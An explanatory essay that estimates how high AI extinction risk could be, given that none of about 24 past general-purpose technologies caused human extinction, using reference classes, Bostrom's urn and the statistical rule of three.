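# Upper bounds on extinction risk from the record of general-purpose technologies

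## The argument and the quantity it estimates

A general-purpose technology is one that people use across most of an economy, that keeps improving, and that makes many further inventions possible. Electricity is the standard example. It carried telegraph messages and lit streets, then let factory owners put a motor on each machine, and it made radio and computing possible. Economists have listed such technologies, from the domestication of plants to the internet, and one list has 24 entries.

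None of the 24 has caused human extinction. That fact bears on the debate about artificial intelligence (AI), which economists often describe as another general-purpose technology. Hundreds of scientists, developers and other public figures have warned that AI development could end in human extinction, as Critch and Tsimerman (2025) note in their catalogue of ways it might happen. The reply from the historical record, in its simplest form, goes like this:

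1. Humanity has adopted about two dozen general-purpose technologies.
2. None of them ended humanity.
3. AI is another general-purpose technology.
4. So the risk that AI causes human extinction is probably low.

People have made this argument in several versions. A writer on the economics website Econlib applied it to fears about industrialization, population growth, nuclear physics and computers, arguing that anyone can imagine a nightmare but disasters are rare, and that a forecaster should start from that. The blogger Scott Alexander, in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* (2023), wrote out the version about inventions in order to attack it. In that version, none of the hundred major inventions since agriculture killed humanity, so the rate is "about 0%". The word "about" matters because one in a million and one in twenty are both small compared with a coin flip, but nobody would treat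 them alike if human survival were at stake. Turning the record into numbers is a way to find out how low a risk it can support.

### Reference classes and base rates

A reference class is a set of past cases used to estimate the probability of an event in a new case. The base rate is how often that event happened in the class. For example, in *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*, the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt defined a catastrophe as an event that killed at least 1 percent of the world's population within a decade. He counted 11 since 1500, which gives a base rate of about 2 percent a year. When he raised the threshold to 10 percent of the population, the rate fell to about 0.2 percent a year.

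Steinhardt also used a form of the argument about technology. He reasoned that the mere presence of a new technology cannot raise the risk far above the base rate, because people have developed many technologies and none has caused a catastrophe in his sense. But he then looked for technologies that share features with the wars, famines and epidemics that did kill on that scale, and he included AI among them.

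*AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, a survey of reference classes for AI risk by the economist Zach Freitas-Groff (2023), cites research on forecasting as a reason to start from a base rate. Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo concluded that forecasts based on similar past cases are much more likely to be realistic than those based on the details of the case at hand. Philip Tetlock and Dan Gardner observed that the best forecasters typically start from a base rate and then adjust it.

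The estimate depends heavily on the choice of reference class, though. Alexander answered the hundred inventions with another class, the dozen or so occasions on which an early human species gave rise to a more intelligent one that then wiped it out, and got a base rate of about 100 percent. Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), argue that AI extinction risk has no reference class that would make such an estimate reliable. Arithmetic cannot settle that dispute, because anyone who calculates AI's risk from the list of general-purpose technologies has already assumed that AI belongs with electricity and the steam engine.

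If it does, the evidence is that none of the 24 listed technologies has caused human extinction. Twenty-four cases cannot show that the risk is zero, so we cannot estimate it by dividing the number of events by the number of cases, as Steinhardt could divide 11 events by the number of years. Two dice have a 1 in 36 chance of landing on a double six, or just under 3 percent, and 24 rolls are slightly more likely than not to produce none. Similarly, if every general-purpose technology had carried that much risk of extinction, humanity would still have had about a 51 percent chance of surviving all 24.

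If each of the 24 technologies had carried a 50% chance of causing extinction, the probability of surviving all of them would have been about 1 in 17 million. Humanity's survival is therefore strong evidence against very high risks, but it does little to distinguish among low ones.

### The chance that one technology ever causes extinction

The argument estimates the per-technology risk *p*, the chance that a technology drawn from the class ever causes human extinction. Critch and Tsimerman instead write of "omnicidal" events, which kill all or almost all humans. This difference does not change the count, since no general-purpose technology has come near killing almost everyone.

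Unlike a yearly risk, *p* is defined without a deadline. A per-technology risk of 4 percent could be spread over a century at roughly 0.04 percent a year, fall almost entirely in the first decade, or come after three hundred years of almost no risk. The clean record is a count of technologies, so it doesn't show when the risk falls. The two kinds of figure are easy to confuse because yearly risks look small until they are added up. Steinhardt converts his estimate of 0.2 percent a year, for events that kill a tenth of humanity, into about 5 percent over 25 years.

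*p* is also not the risk by 2100. For any one technology, the risk of extinction by a fixed date is at most the risk that it ever causes extinction, and it is smaller if some of the danger lies later. Freitas-Groff makes separate estimates for the first ten years after an invention, for the first fifty, and, where he can, for all time. He reasons that what ultimately matters is whether a preventable catastrophe ever happens, but that nearer risks may matter more because people may be better able to prevent the distant ones.

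The per-technology risk has no time limit, so it covers everything a technology will ever do, while the clean record covers only what has happened so far. Farming has existed for about ten thousand years and the internet for a few decades. Counting the internet as a finished, harmless trial assumes that most of its danger, if it had any, would have appeared by now.

Extinction is also just one of the outcomes people fear from AI. The broader term, existential risk, also covers outcomes where people survive but permanently lose control of their future. Freitas-Groff estimated extinction and loss of control separately for superhuman artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people across the board. His average estimates of the probability of extinction by 2070 ranged from about 0.03 to 4 percent. His average estimates of the share of current human resources that such AI would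 come to control ranged from about 16 to 26 percent. A probability and a share are different quantities, but these estimates show why a low risk of extinction should not be taken to mean that the other risks are low.

### Bostrom's urn

Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, and gray ones are moderately harmful or mixed blessings. A black ball is a technology that "invariably or by default destroys the civilization that invents it". People cannot put a ball back, because they cannot un-invent a technology. Humanity has drawn a great many balls so far, and none was black. *How vulnerable is the world?* (Bostrom and van der Merwe, 2021), a popular version of the essay, attributes this to luck rather than to any special care or wisdom.

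The observation that reassures optimists therefore leaves Bostrom uneasy. He leaves open whether the urn holds a black ball, and thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it doesn't.

His black balls need not cause extinction. For most of the essay, the threshold is the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world economic output that lasts over a decade. His urn also holds many more technologies than the economists' lists, since he counts scientific ideas, institutions and ideologies as well as machines.

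The lower bar matters when the urn is used to estimate extinction risk. Bostrom suggests that the European inventions behind ocean travel and conquest could count as a black ball for the indigenous populations of the Americas, Australia and Tasmania. One of those inventions, the three-masted sailing ship, is on the economists' list, but the record still contains no extinction because humanity as a whole survived. A bound based on this record applies only to human extinction, so it offers little reassurance to a society that fears destruction by someone else's technology.

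In terms of the urn, *p* can be read in two ways. It may be the share of technologies that are lethal, if each one is lethal or harmless before anyone invents it. Or it may be the chance that a technology causes extinction, if the same invention could turn out either way. Nuclear weapons illustrate both readings, and the details here come from Bostrom. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller worried that a nuclear explosion might set off a runaway reaction in the air or the sea. The laws of physics already determined whether it would, and scientists correctly calculated that the atmosphere would not ignite. Such calculations can fail, though. In 1954 American scientists expected about 6 megatons from the Castle Bravo bomb test and got 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would not contribute. The Cuban missile crisis looks more like a matter of chance, because its outcome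 depended on what a few people decided. President Kennedy later put the probability of nuclear war at between one in three and one in two.

Both readings give the same probabilities. The next draw carries a 5 percent risk whether 5 in every 100 technologies are certain to cause extinction or every technology has a 5 percent chance of causing it. If the urn is large and draws are independent, the probability of *n* draws without an extinction is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, where *p* is the average risk per technology. The readings differ about the technologies humanity has already survived. If lethality is fixed in advance, those technologies were always harmless, but if it is a matter of chance, humanity may have survived them by luck.

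### An upper bound and a best estimate

The same 24 cases yield both an upper bound and a best estimate for *p*, the extinction risk per technology. The upper bound is the largest value of *p* that the clean record does not rule out at a stated confidence level. At the 95 percent level it is about 12 percent, because if *p* were higher, a run of 24 technologies without an extinction would happen less than one time in twenty. The best estimate is the single probability to use when betting on the next technology. Laplace's rule of succession puts it at about 4 percent.

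The 12 percent figure is an upper bound on the risk, not a forecast, because a true risk of one in a billion would also fit a record of no extinctions. The 4 percent figure is the best estimate, and the true risk could be higher. If it were 8 percent, humanity would still have had about a 14 percent chance of surviving all 24 technologies. Unlike the upper bound, the best estimate depends on a prior, meaning the probabilities that someone assigns to the possible values of *p* before looking at the record.

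Freitas-Groff published a calculation of this kind that separates the estimate from the upper bound. He collected past inventions that an observer at the time might reasonably have feared would cause extinction. Over a fifty-year horizon, his estimates averaged about 4 percent and ranged from 0.6 to 6.3 percent, depending on how he counted the threatening inventions. He expected these estimates to be too high as forecasts because they leave out all other evidence. The average matches the 4 percent from general-purpose technologies partly by accident, since he used other lists and a different prior. He also calculated upper bounds, the rates above which a record without extinctions would have less than a 1 percent chance of occurring, and these averaged about 31 percent.

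Anyone who makes the calculation for general-purpose technologies, or checks someone else's, has to take these steps:

1. Fix the list and count the technologies on it. The count is *n*, here 24, and a longer list lowers both the bound and the estimate.
2. Choose a confidence level and calculate the upper bound. At 95 percent a shortcut called the rule of three does this in one line.
3. Choose a prior and calculate the estimate for the next technology.
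4. Decide whether survivors may count their own survival as evidence. Had any of the 24 caused extinction, nobody would be here to count.
5. Decide whether AI is enough like the listed technologies for either number to carry over. Bostrom himself remarks that a more realistic urn would hold balls of different textures, so that a person could get some clue to the color of a ball before drawing it.
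6. Set the results beside published estimates of AI extinction risk and beside the risks that society accepts elsewhere. A 4 percent chance of extinction may look low to someone who expected 50 percent, and no regulator would accept it for a bridge.

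## Choosing a list and counting the technologies

The figure of 24 comes from *Economic Transformations* (2005), a book about economic growth over the last ten thousand years. Its authors, the economists Lipsey, Carlaw and Bekar, wanted to explain how the West became so rich. They argued that a series of technologies had each transformed its economy and society. Their list, with approximate dates, looks like this:

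| Period | Technologies | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1000 BC | Domestication of plants (9000–8000 BC), domestication of animals (8500–7500 BC), smelting of ore (8000–7000 BC), wheel (4000–3000 BC), writing (3400–3200 BC), bronze (2800 BC), iron (1200 BC) | 7 |
| Middle Ages to 1700 | Water wheel (early Middle Ages), three-masted sailing ship (15th century), printing (16th century) | 3 |
| 1700 to 1900 | Factory system and steam engine (late 18th century), railways and iron steamship (mid-19th century), internal combustion engine and electricity (late 19th century) | 6 |
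| 20th century | Automobile, airplane, mass production, computer, lean production, internet, biotechnology | 7 |
| 21st century | Nanotechnology | 1 |

Most entries are products or processes, but three are ways of organizing work: the factory system, mass production and lean production (manufacturing with little stock or waste, which Toyota pioneered). The dates are loose. For example, the Romans already had water wheels, so the early medieval date can only refer to their widespread use.

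The list begins with farming because its authors treated older inventions as foundations for the rest. Wikipedia's *General-purpose technology* names five of these older inventions: spoken language, clothing, fire, pottery and sharp-edged weapons. Adding them would bring the total to 29, and the record would still contain no extinction.

### Nanotechnology, money and the number 24

Nanotechnology, the last row of the table, is hard to count as a completed case. It means making materials and devices a few billionths of a meter across, and in 2005 it was mostly undeveloped. The book appears to have listed it as a technology still to come, which leaves 23 that had already arrived.

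Suleyman and Bhaskar's popular book *The Coming Wave*, a warning about AI and synthetic biology, helps to confirm this. They take the number 24 from what they call one major study, then count seven technologies before 1000 BC, six between 1700 and 1900, and seven in the last hundred years, which makes 20. The water wheel, the sailing ship and printing fall between the first two periods and bring the total to 23. The missing one is almost certainly nanotechnology.

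Later writers still treated nanotechnology as a candidate. Youtie, Iacopetta and Graham (2007), in *Assessing the nature of nanotechnology*, asked whether it was an "emerging" general-purpose technology. Lipsey, Carlaw and Bekar, who compiled the 2005 list, still called it "emerging" in 2018. *AI and the Opportunity for Shared Prosperity* (2024) grouped it with blockchain and the internet of things as candidates, many of which have so far proved limited in their uses.

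Other versions of the list reach 24 with different technologies. One that circulates online in connection with *The Coming Wave* includes money and leaves out nanotechnology. But money can't be among the seven early technologies that Suleyman and Bhaskar count, because it would make eight. Wikipedia's table includes money, nanotechnology and AI, for a total of 26. By March 2022 a Wikipedia editor had noted that the table contained more than 24 technologies and that nobody had explained where the extra ones came from. According to a review of Suleyman's book in Æther, a journal of the US Air Force's university, he counts 24 previous technologies and a 25th in progress.

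Two people can both cite "the 24 general-purpose technologies" and mean different sets, because people have repeated the number more carefully than the list. This hardly affects the result, since counting 24 technologies instead of 23 lowers the 95 percent upper bound by only about half a percentage point.

### How a technology qualifies

In 2005 the authors defined a general-purpose technology as a single, recognizable technology that starts with much room for improvement and ends up with wide use, many uses and many spillover effects. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) adopts this definition but acknowledges that it is very broad. The authors later spelled out what they meant. Bekar, Carlaw and Lipsey, in *General Purpose Technologies in Theory, Application and Controversy* (2018), a review of the research, give six characteristics:

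1. The technology develops together with a cluster of supporting technologies. Engineers use computers to design chips, for instance, and the chips go into better computers.
2. It makes many inventions possible outside that cluster. Electricity helped make the electronic computer possible, and the computer made the internet possible.
3. Some of the inventions that follow from it transform society, politics or the economy, as social media changed political communication.
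4. It has no close substitutes. Most modern devices that run on electricity could not run on anything else.
5. It has applications across most or all of the economy. It can have many different uses, like electricity, or a single use that almost every industry needs, like the railways.
6. It starts out crude, often with a narrow range of uses, and becomes more complex over time.

Bekar and colleagues deliberately left productivity growth out of their six criteria. They wanted to ask whether general-purpose technologies raise growth, and including growth among the criteria would have made the answer yes by definition. They also excluded scientific principles such as calculus and mechanical advantage, which helped people develop many technologies, and put them in a separate class of general-purpose principles.

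The authors admit that the boundary is vague. Technologies range continuously from very specific to very general, so the difference between a general-purpose technology and one that falls just short is a matter of degree. They point out that economists draw similar lines elsewhere, for example when they divide industries into capital-intensive and labor-intensive ones. The vagueness does little harm to a theory of growth, but it is a problem for a count, because the total depends on which borderline cases are included.

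There is also no definite moment when a technology joins the class. The electronic computer clearly did not qualify in 1950 and clearly did in 1990, but historians could disagree about the year it first qualified. Some technologies with many of the right characteristics never qualify. Engineers could not make hydrogen fuel cells, for example, efficient enough for most of the economy to adopt them.

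The 2018 review also changes the count. It says that lasers meet its criteria, since astronomers, shops and hospitals all use them and many later developments depended on them. Lasers caused no great upheaval because they fitted easily into the existing economy. They are not on the 2005 list, so that list omits at least one technology that meets its authors' own criteria.

There may well be other general-purpose technologies. Bekar and colleagues argue that a historian can prove a technology is general-purpose by showing that it has all six characteristics, but usually can't prove that it isn't, because further research might find a characteristic that earlier work missed. If they are right, the list is closer to a minimum than to a complete inventory.

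The economic historian Joel Mokyr reviewed the 2005 book favorably but questioned some of its entries (Mokyr 2006). He asked why the wheel should qualify and not the ball bearing, the pulley or the lever. A general-purpose technology has to complement a lot of other techniques, and he wrote that "how many is a lot the reader must decide". He thought ships and printing presses differ from electricity because they each produce one kind of output, while electricity is used to make countless other things. He also doubted that "factory production" is a technique at all. Leaving out the two kinds of ship, printing and the factory system would shorten the list by four.

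Cave, Waterson and Battisti (2023), in *Economic Impact of Significant New Deployment of Infrastructure*, criticize the fourth characteristic because almost every general-purpose technology has substitutes, even if they are worse. In the 1930s, for example, the gas and electricity industries competed hard for the household market. But Bekar and colleagues use this characteristic to exclude screws and felt-tipped pens, so a list without it needs another way to exclude them.

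Researchers have disputed whether even electricity belongs on the list. Petra Moser and Tom Nicholas reported in 2004 that later patents cited electricity patents less often than other patents, and that those citations came from a narrower range of industries. Bekar and colleagues replied that the inventor of a washing machine or a radio has no reason to cite a patent on electricity, although neither device would work without it. This reply is convincing, but the dispute shows how much the list depends on the measure, since a citation test that casts doubt on electricity could exclude almost any technology.

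### Shorter lists

Many economists use a much shorter list. *Artificial Intelligence as a general-purpose technology* (Crafts, 2021) covers steam, electricity, and information and communications technology. The IMF's *A New Industrial Revolution?* (2025) uses the same three and matches each to an industrial revolution: steam in the late 18th century, electricity from the late 19th, and computing and communications from the late 20th.

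The short lists come from a higher threshold. In a 2005 comparison of electricity and information technology, Boyan Jovanovic and Peter Rousseau reserved the term "general-purpose technology" for methods of producing and inventing important enough to have a "protracted aggregate impact", meaning a long-lasting effect on the whole economy. Lasers fail that test, as would much of the longer list.

Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg, who introduced the term in the 1990s, wrote that "a handful" of such technologies exist in any period, so Bekar and colleagues group them with those who favor longer lists. Bekar and colleagues also prefer a longer list because they want to study how general-purpose technologies compete with and build on one another, as steam competed with water wheels and electricity with steam. A list with only one technology per era would not allow such comparisons.

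In *Is War Necessary for Economic Growth?* (2006), the agricultural economist Vernon Ruttan discussed six general-purpose technologies: mass production with interchangeable parts, aircraft, nuclear energy, computers and semiconductors, the internet, and the space industries. He was studying how military spending had shaped civilian technology, so he picked cases where it had played a large part rather than trying to list every general-purpose technology in history. According to Wikipedia's summary, he thought most of the six would have appeared without military spending, though more slowly, but that nuclear power would not have.

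Of these lists, only Ruttan's includes nuclear energy. *Measuring artificial intelligence* (2022) argues against including it because nuclear power never became general enough to spread through many sectors. Whether to include it matters more for a safety calculation than for a history of growth, because nuclear fission is the technology on these lists that people have most feared as a cause of human extinction.

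### Field's objection

The economic historian Alexander Field doubted that general-purpose technologies are a real class. His 2011 criticisms, which Bekar and colleagues quote and answer, begin with the problem of telling these technologies apart from other important inventions. The cotton gin had one purpose and arguably very large economic effects. The felt-tipped pen has many purposes and barely improved on what came before. If inventions can so easily be general or important without being both, Field suggested, it is unclear what the category adds.

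He also asked whether even steam, electricity and computing, which are on everyone's list, have histories similar enough for them to be treated as one kind of thing. A theory that generalizes from three very different histories might obscure more than it explains.

The authors reply to the first point that nothing in their theory prevents other inventions from having large effects, and that the felt-tipped pen does not qualify because it has close substitutes. On the second point, they concede that the three technologies developed differently and affected the economy in different ways. But all three have the six characteristics, and every theory ignores some differences. An economist who studies competition, for example, groups firms into monopolies and competitive industries and ignores most of what happens inside each firm. The authors judge a grouping by whether it helps to explain something,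 and they think this one helps to explain long-run growth.

The reply to Field defends the category well for its original purpose, but supports other uses of it much less. Economists can group steam and computing together because both spread widely and led to further inventions, which explains something about growth. The reply doesn't address whether those features also explain anything about the chance of extinction.

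### What a list made for studying growth leaves out

Most of the literature on general-purpose technologies is in economics. *Engines of Power* (2021), a study of electricity, AI and military power, reports a search of the journal archive JSTOR that found 365 articles mentioning the term, including 262 in economics and 33 in political science and international relations combined. The people who drew up the lists were thinking about output and productivity, and did not use danger as a criterion.

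Nobody put a technology on the list because it had turned out to be safe, so the clean record is not simply the result of choosing harmless examples. Several entries did enormous harm. Bronze made organized warfare possible, and the three-masted ship enabled European colonialism and the Atlantic slave trade, as the authors describe.

But the lists also omit technologies that someone worried about extinction would want to examine. In 1620 Francis Bacon named printing, gunpowder and the compass as the three inventions that had most changed the world. Unger quotes him in *Ships, shipping, technological change and global economic growth, 1400-1800* (2023) as an early example of such a list. Printing is one of the 24, and the compass belongs to the group of navigation technologies around the three-masted ship, but gunpowder is missing. A weapon can transform the world without being useful across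 the economy, and *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* notes more generally that a technology may be transformative in a narrower sense without being general enough to qualify. Nuclear weapons and engineered viruses will therefore never appear on a list of this kind, however dangerous they are.

A technology also gets onto the list only after it has spread widely, which favors safer ones. If people find an invention frightening enough, they may restrict it before it reaches most of the economy. Suleyman and Bhaskar argue that this happened to nuclear technology, which stayed contained because the nuclear powers deliberately limited its spread and because the weapons are so complex and expensive to build. To the extent that governments contain the most dangerous inventions, the technologies on the list will look safer than inventions in general. This effect is probably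 modest for older entries such as the wheel, which nobody was able to regulate, but it could be larger for recent ones.

Strictly speaking, a technology has passed the test only when it can no longer cause extinction, and very few have reached that point. According to Bekar and colleagues, the three-masted sailing ship has almost disappeared and the classic steam engine survives only in specialized niches, while electricity remains a general-purpose technology and will for a long time. Farming and writing are also still in use, though after thousands of years most people would be surprised if either turned out to be lethal in some new way.

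The seven entries from the 20th century have much shorter records. Biotechnology is the clearest example, and the list's compilers called it "emerging" in 2018. Suleyman and Bhaskar describe a seminar where a speaker showed how cheap DNA synthesizers had become and concluded that a single person today probably "has the capacity to kill a billion people". The other participants refused to believe it. Whether or not the speaker was right, the worst risks that people associate with biotechnology lie in the future, and counting 23 or 24 technologies means treating it as a case that ended well. Requiring at least a century of widespread use before counting a technology as safe would remove most or all of the 20th-century entries, leaving about 16.

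The entries also differ greatly in power. It is hard to see how the wheel, for example, could have caused human extinction. They are not independent either, because the internet needed computers and computers needed electricity. *Position* (2023), a critique of common claims about language models, cites this nesting of technologies inside others as one reason economists have struggled to say what belongs in the class.

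### Which number to use

The 95 percent upper bound on the risk per technology is about 63 percent when *n* is 3 and about 11 percent when *n* is 26. Each technology added to the list lowers the bound by less than the one before.

One reason to count only steam, electricity and computing is that almost nobody disputes them. Someone who expects AI to transform the whole economy might also say that only these three operated on a similar scale. But three cases can support almost no conclusion about risk. The higher threshold also has little to do with safety, since a technology can risk killing people without showing up in national productivity figures.

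Ruttan's list of six technologies would appeal to someone who thinks that extinction by technology only became possible in modern times. It leaves out bronze and the water wheel, which never posed such a threat, and includes nuclear energy, which might. But Ruttan chose his cases for their military connections, so the list also leaves out steam and electricity, though no one has suggested that they aren't general-purpose technologies.

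The most accurate count of the 2005 list is 23, which leaves out nanotechnology because it had not arrived when the list was published. This count suits anyone who wants to rely on a single published source and include only technologies that had already arrived.

The usual figure of 24 is still reasonable, although the usual explanation for it is wrong. Lasers meet the list's criteria and have been in wide use for decades, so adding them to the 23 gives 24 without counting nanotechnology. Adding money instead would also give 24, for those who accept it as a general-purpose technology. The bound is about 12 percent with either 23 or 24, so there is little reason to abandon the usual figure.

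Wikipedia's count of 26 is the hardest to defend, because it includes AI. The calculation is meant to estimate the risk from AI, whose outcome is not yet known, so counting AI among the technologies that did not cause extinction would assume part of the answer. This is a reason to leave AI out even though many economists consider it a general-purpose technology and *AI and the Economy* (2026) finds that it meets all three criteria economists normally use. Without AI, Wikipedia's table has 25 entries, one of which is nanotechnology.

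## Calculating the upper bound with the rule of three

We can calculate the upper bound from the count of 24 technologies in a few lines of algebra. We first choose how improbable a record with no extinctions must be under a given value of the per-technology risk *p* for us to reject that value.

Statisticians usually draw the line at 5 percent, which is where the "95 percent" in a 95 percent bound comes from. The calculation then goes like this:

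1. If a technology has probability *p* of causing extinction, it has probability 1 − *p* of not causing it.
2. The probability that *n* technologies in a row cause no extinction is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Multiplying in this way assumes that the outcome of one technology has no effect on the others, which is only roughly true.
3. The bound is the value of *p* that makes this probability exactly 5 percent, so (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.
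4. Taking the *n*th root of both sides and rearranging gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). The 24th root of 0.05 is about 0.883, so the bound for 24 technologies is 11.7 percent.

The rule of three makes the upper bound easy to estimate mentally because it avoids taking a 24th root. Taking natural logarithms of both sides in step 3 gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is −2.996, or about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *np* is about 3 and *p* is about 3/*n*. For 24 technologies, that gives 12.5 percent, slightly more than the exact answer.

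In *Estimating the chances of something that hasn't happened yet*, Cook derives the rule in the same way and applies it to proofreading. A reader who finds 7 typos in 20 pages might put the chance of a typo at 7 in 20 per page. A reader who finds none in 20 pages can say that the chance is probably less than 3 in 20, or 15 percent, but would be rash to conclude that the book has no typos. After 200 pages without a typo, the bound drops to 1.5 percent, but it never reaches zero.

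The 3 in the rule comes from choosing 95 percent confidence. At 90 percent confidence it becomes 2.3, and the exact bound for 24 technologies is about 9 percent. At 99 percent it becomes 4.6, and the bound is about 17 percent. The 95 percent convention comes from ordinary research, where mistakes can usually be corrected later, so someone who thinks human extinction calls for more caution has a reason to prefer 99 percent.

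### A rule from medicine

Medical researchers often have to judge the risk of a new drug or operation that has not yet harmed anyone. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, trace the rule of three to a 1981 note by the statistician Thomas Louis and to Hanley and Lippman-Hand's 1983 article "If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?" in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*. The idea is probably older, since *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a paper on drug safety, dates the rule's first appearance in the medical literature to 1975 and describes its origin as unknown.

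Hanley and Lippman-Hand used the example of a contrast agent, a substance given to patients to make organs show up on a scan. The standard agent causes a serious reaction in about 15 of every 10,000 patients. The first report on a new agent covers 167 patients, none of whom had the reaction. The upper bound is 3/167, or 1.8 percent, so the report doesn't rule out a risk 12 times as high as that of the old agent. If the two agents were equally dangerous, there would be about a 78 percent chance of seeing no reactions in a group this size. Doctors would need to observe about 2,000 patients without a reaction before the bound fell to the old agent's known risk.

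By the mid-1990s keyhole surgery was booming, and surgeons were reporting series of operations without a single death or even a complication. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, a group of surgeons in Cologne (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) reminded doctors to think of 3/*n* whenever they read about a complication rate of zero, or had not yet had a disaster of their own. They called 3/*n* the "maximum risk". The phrase is easy to remember but a little too strong, since a surgeon may have a clean record through luck even when the true risk is higher than the bound.

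### Bounds for longer and shorter lists

The lists of general-purpose technologies vary in length from three entries to about 26, and the bound varies with them:

| List | *n* | Rule of three | Exact 95 percent bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steam, electricity and computing | 3 | 100% | 63% |
| Ruttan's six technologies | 6 | 50% | 39% |
| Entries with at least a century of wide use | about 16 | 19% | 17% |
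| The 2005 list without nanotechnology | 23 | 13.0% | 12.2% |
| The usual count | 24 | 12.5% | 11.7% |
| Wikipedia's table | 26 | 11.5% | 10.9% |

The rule of three fails for the shortest lists, at the top of the table. With three technologies it gives an upper bound of 100 percent, which excludes nothing, and with two it would give 150 percent. The rule replaces ln(1 − *p*) with −*p*, which is accurate only when *p* is small. At a risk of 12 percent the two differ by less than a percentage point, but at 63 percent ln(1 − *p*) is about −1, while −*p* is −0.63. As a result, the rule always overstates the bound. Eypasch and his co-authors recommended it only for more than 30 cases. A list of 24 falls just short of that, and the exact formula is easy to use, but the difference of 0.8 of a percentage point is much smaller than the other uncertainties in the argument.

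Halving the bound would require doubling the list, and a record of 48 technologies would still be consistent with a risk of 6 percent. The hundred major inventions in the argument that Scott Alexander criticized would lower the bound to 3 percent. Even if every invention belonged on that list, the record alone could not justify treating the risk as zero.

A longer list lowers the bound for AI only if the added entries are technologies on the same scale as AI. Dividing existing entries, for example splitting electricity into lighting, motors, heating and telegraphy, does not lower it. One of Cook's readers raised the same issue when he asked how 200 clean pages and 200 clean sentences could both give a bound of 1.5 percent. Cook replied that one is a bound on the chance of a typo on a page and the other on the chance of a typo in a sentence. Similarly, if each of the 24 technologies were split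 into ten applications, the count would rise to 240 and the bound would fall to about 1.2 percent per application. But the next general-purpose technology would also have ten applications, and ten risks of 1.2 percent add up to nearly 12 percent again.

### What 95 percent confidence means

The 95 percent describes how often the method gives a correct bound. If researchers calculated such bounds for many different risks, at least 95 percent of the bounds would equal or exceed the true risk. Any particular bound is either right or wrong, and the person who calculated it usually can't tell which.

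If the extinction risk per technology were above 11.7 percent, there would have been less than a 5 percent chance of seeing no extinctions across all 24 technologies. People tend to shorten this statement, and two of the short versions are wrong.

Reading the result as a 12 percent risk mistakes the upper bound for an estimate. The value of *p* that makes the clean record most probable is zero. Nobody should use zero as an estimate either, but it shows how far the bound can be from the value that best fits the evidence.

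Using the upper bound as an estimate can make a danger look smaller than it is, even though the bound is meant to be cautious. This happens in a case involving James Smith, who co-wrote the 2002 paper on the rule. His newborn daughter Casey was the first baby to test positive in an experimental screening program for genetic disorders, after about 13,000 babies had correctly tested negative. The chance that she was ill depended on how often the test gave a false alarm, and the rule of three put the upper bound on that rate at 3 in 13,000. Winkler and colleagues calculate that Casey had about a 1.8 percent chance of having the disorder if the rate equaled the bound, but a 5.3 percent chance under their best estimate of the rate, which also took account of what medical experts knew about the test and was less than a third of the bound.

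The same thing can happen with AI. Assuming that past general-purpose technologies ordinarily carried a 12 percent risk of extinction may seem cautious, but it would make an alarming 10 percent risk from AI look normal.

The other mistake is to say that there is a 95 percent chance that AI's risk is below 12 percent. Cook explains that frequentist statistics, on which the bound is based, does not allow such statements. Frequentists treat the true risk as a fixed number, which is either below 12 percent or not, and assign probabilities only to the data.

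This can make a large difference. Suppose 1,000 surgeons each operate on 24 patients, and every operation carries a 15 percent risk of a certain complication. About 20 of the surgeons will get through all 24 operations without one, and each will calculate an upper bound of 11.7 percent, which is too low. The other 980 will have seen at least one complication, so they will calculate correct bounds of 18 percent or more. The method therefore works for 98 percent of the surgeons, but fails for every surgeon who had no complications.

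Now suppose that the true risk is 1 percent. About 786 of the surgeons will have clean records, and the bound of 11.7 percent will be correct for all of them. So a surgeon with a clean record can't work out the chance that the bound is right without a prior, which here means some idea of how common operations with a 1 percent risk are compared with those with a 15 percent risk. With a prior, the surgeon can say that the risk is probably below some figure, and one common choice of prior happens to give almost the same figure as the rule of three.

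Even then, the figure would describe a technology drawn from the class, and applying it to AI would require assuming that AI is a typical member.

### How little 24 cases can separate

The bound gives only one point on a curve. It is more informative to see how probable the clean record would have been under a range of risks:

| Risk per technology | Chance that 24 technologies cause no extinction |
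|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 99.998% |
| 0.1% | 98% |
| 1% | 79% |
| 3% | 48% |
| 10% | 8% |
| 50% | about 1 in 17 million |

A risk of 1 percent per technology is 10,000 times as high as a risk of 1 in a million, but at either level we would probably have survived all 24 technologies. Two people who put the risk at 0.1 percent and 3 percent would therefore have little reason to change their minds after looking at this record.

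A rough way to see where the record starts to matter is to multiply the risk by 24. A risk of about 4 percent would lead one to expect one extinction in 24 technologies, so finding none begins to count against it. At 0.1 percent the expected number is 0.024, and finding none is no surprise at all. (An expected number above 1 makes little sense for extinction, which can happen only once, but the comparison still shows which risks the record can test.)

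Lowering the bound to 5 percent would take a record of 59 technologies with no extinction. A bound of 1 percent would take 299, and a bound of 0.1 percent about 3,000. The 2005 list has seven entries for the 20th century. If people kept adopting general-purpose technologies at that rate and none caused extinction, it would take nearly 4,000 years to reach 299.

The actual risk from past technologies may have been far below 12 percent. Hardly anyone thinks that the wheel had a one in ten chance of ending humanity, but that is because people understand what wheels do, and they would be just as confident if the wheel were the only technology on the list. Anyone who believes that the risk from a new general-purpose technology is below 1 percent may well be right, but they need evidence other than the count.

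### Twenty-four flights of the Space Shuttle

By January 1986 the Space Shuttle had a clean record of the same length. NASA had launched it 24 times since April 1981 and had brought every crew home. On the 25th flight, on January 28, a seal failed in one of the shuttle Challenger's two solid rocket boosters, and all seven people aboard died.

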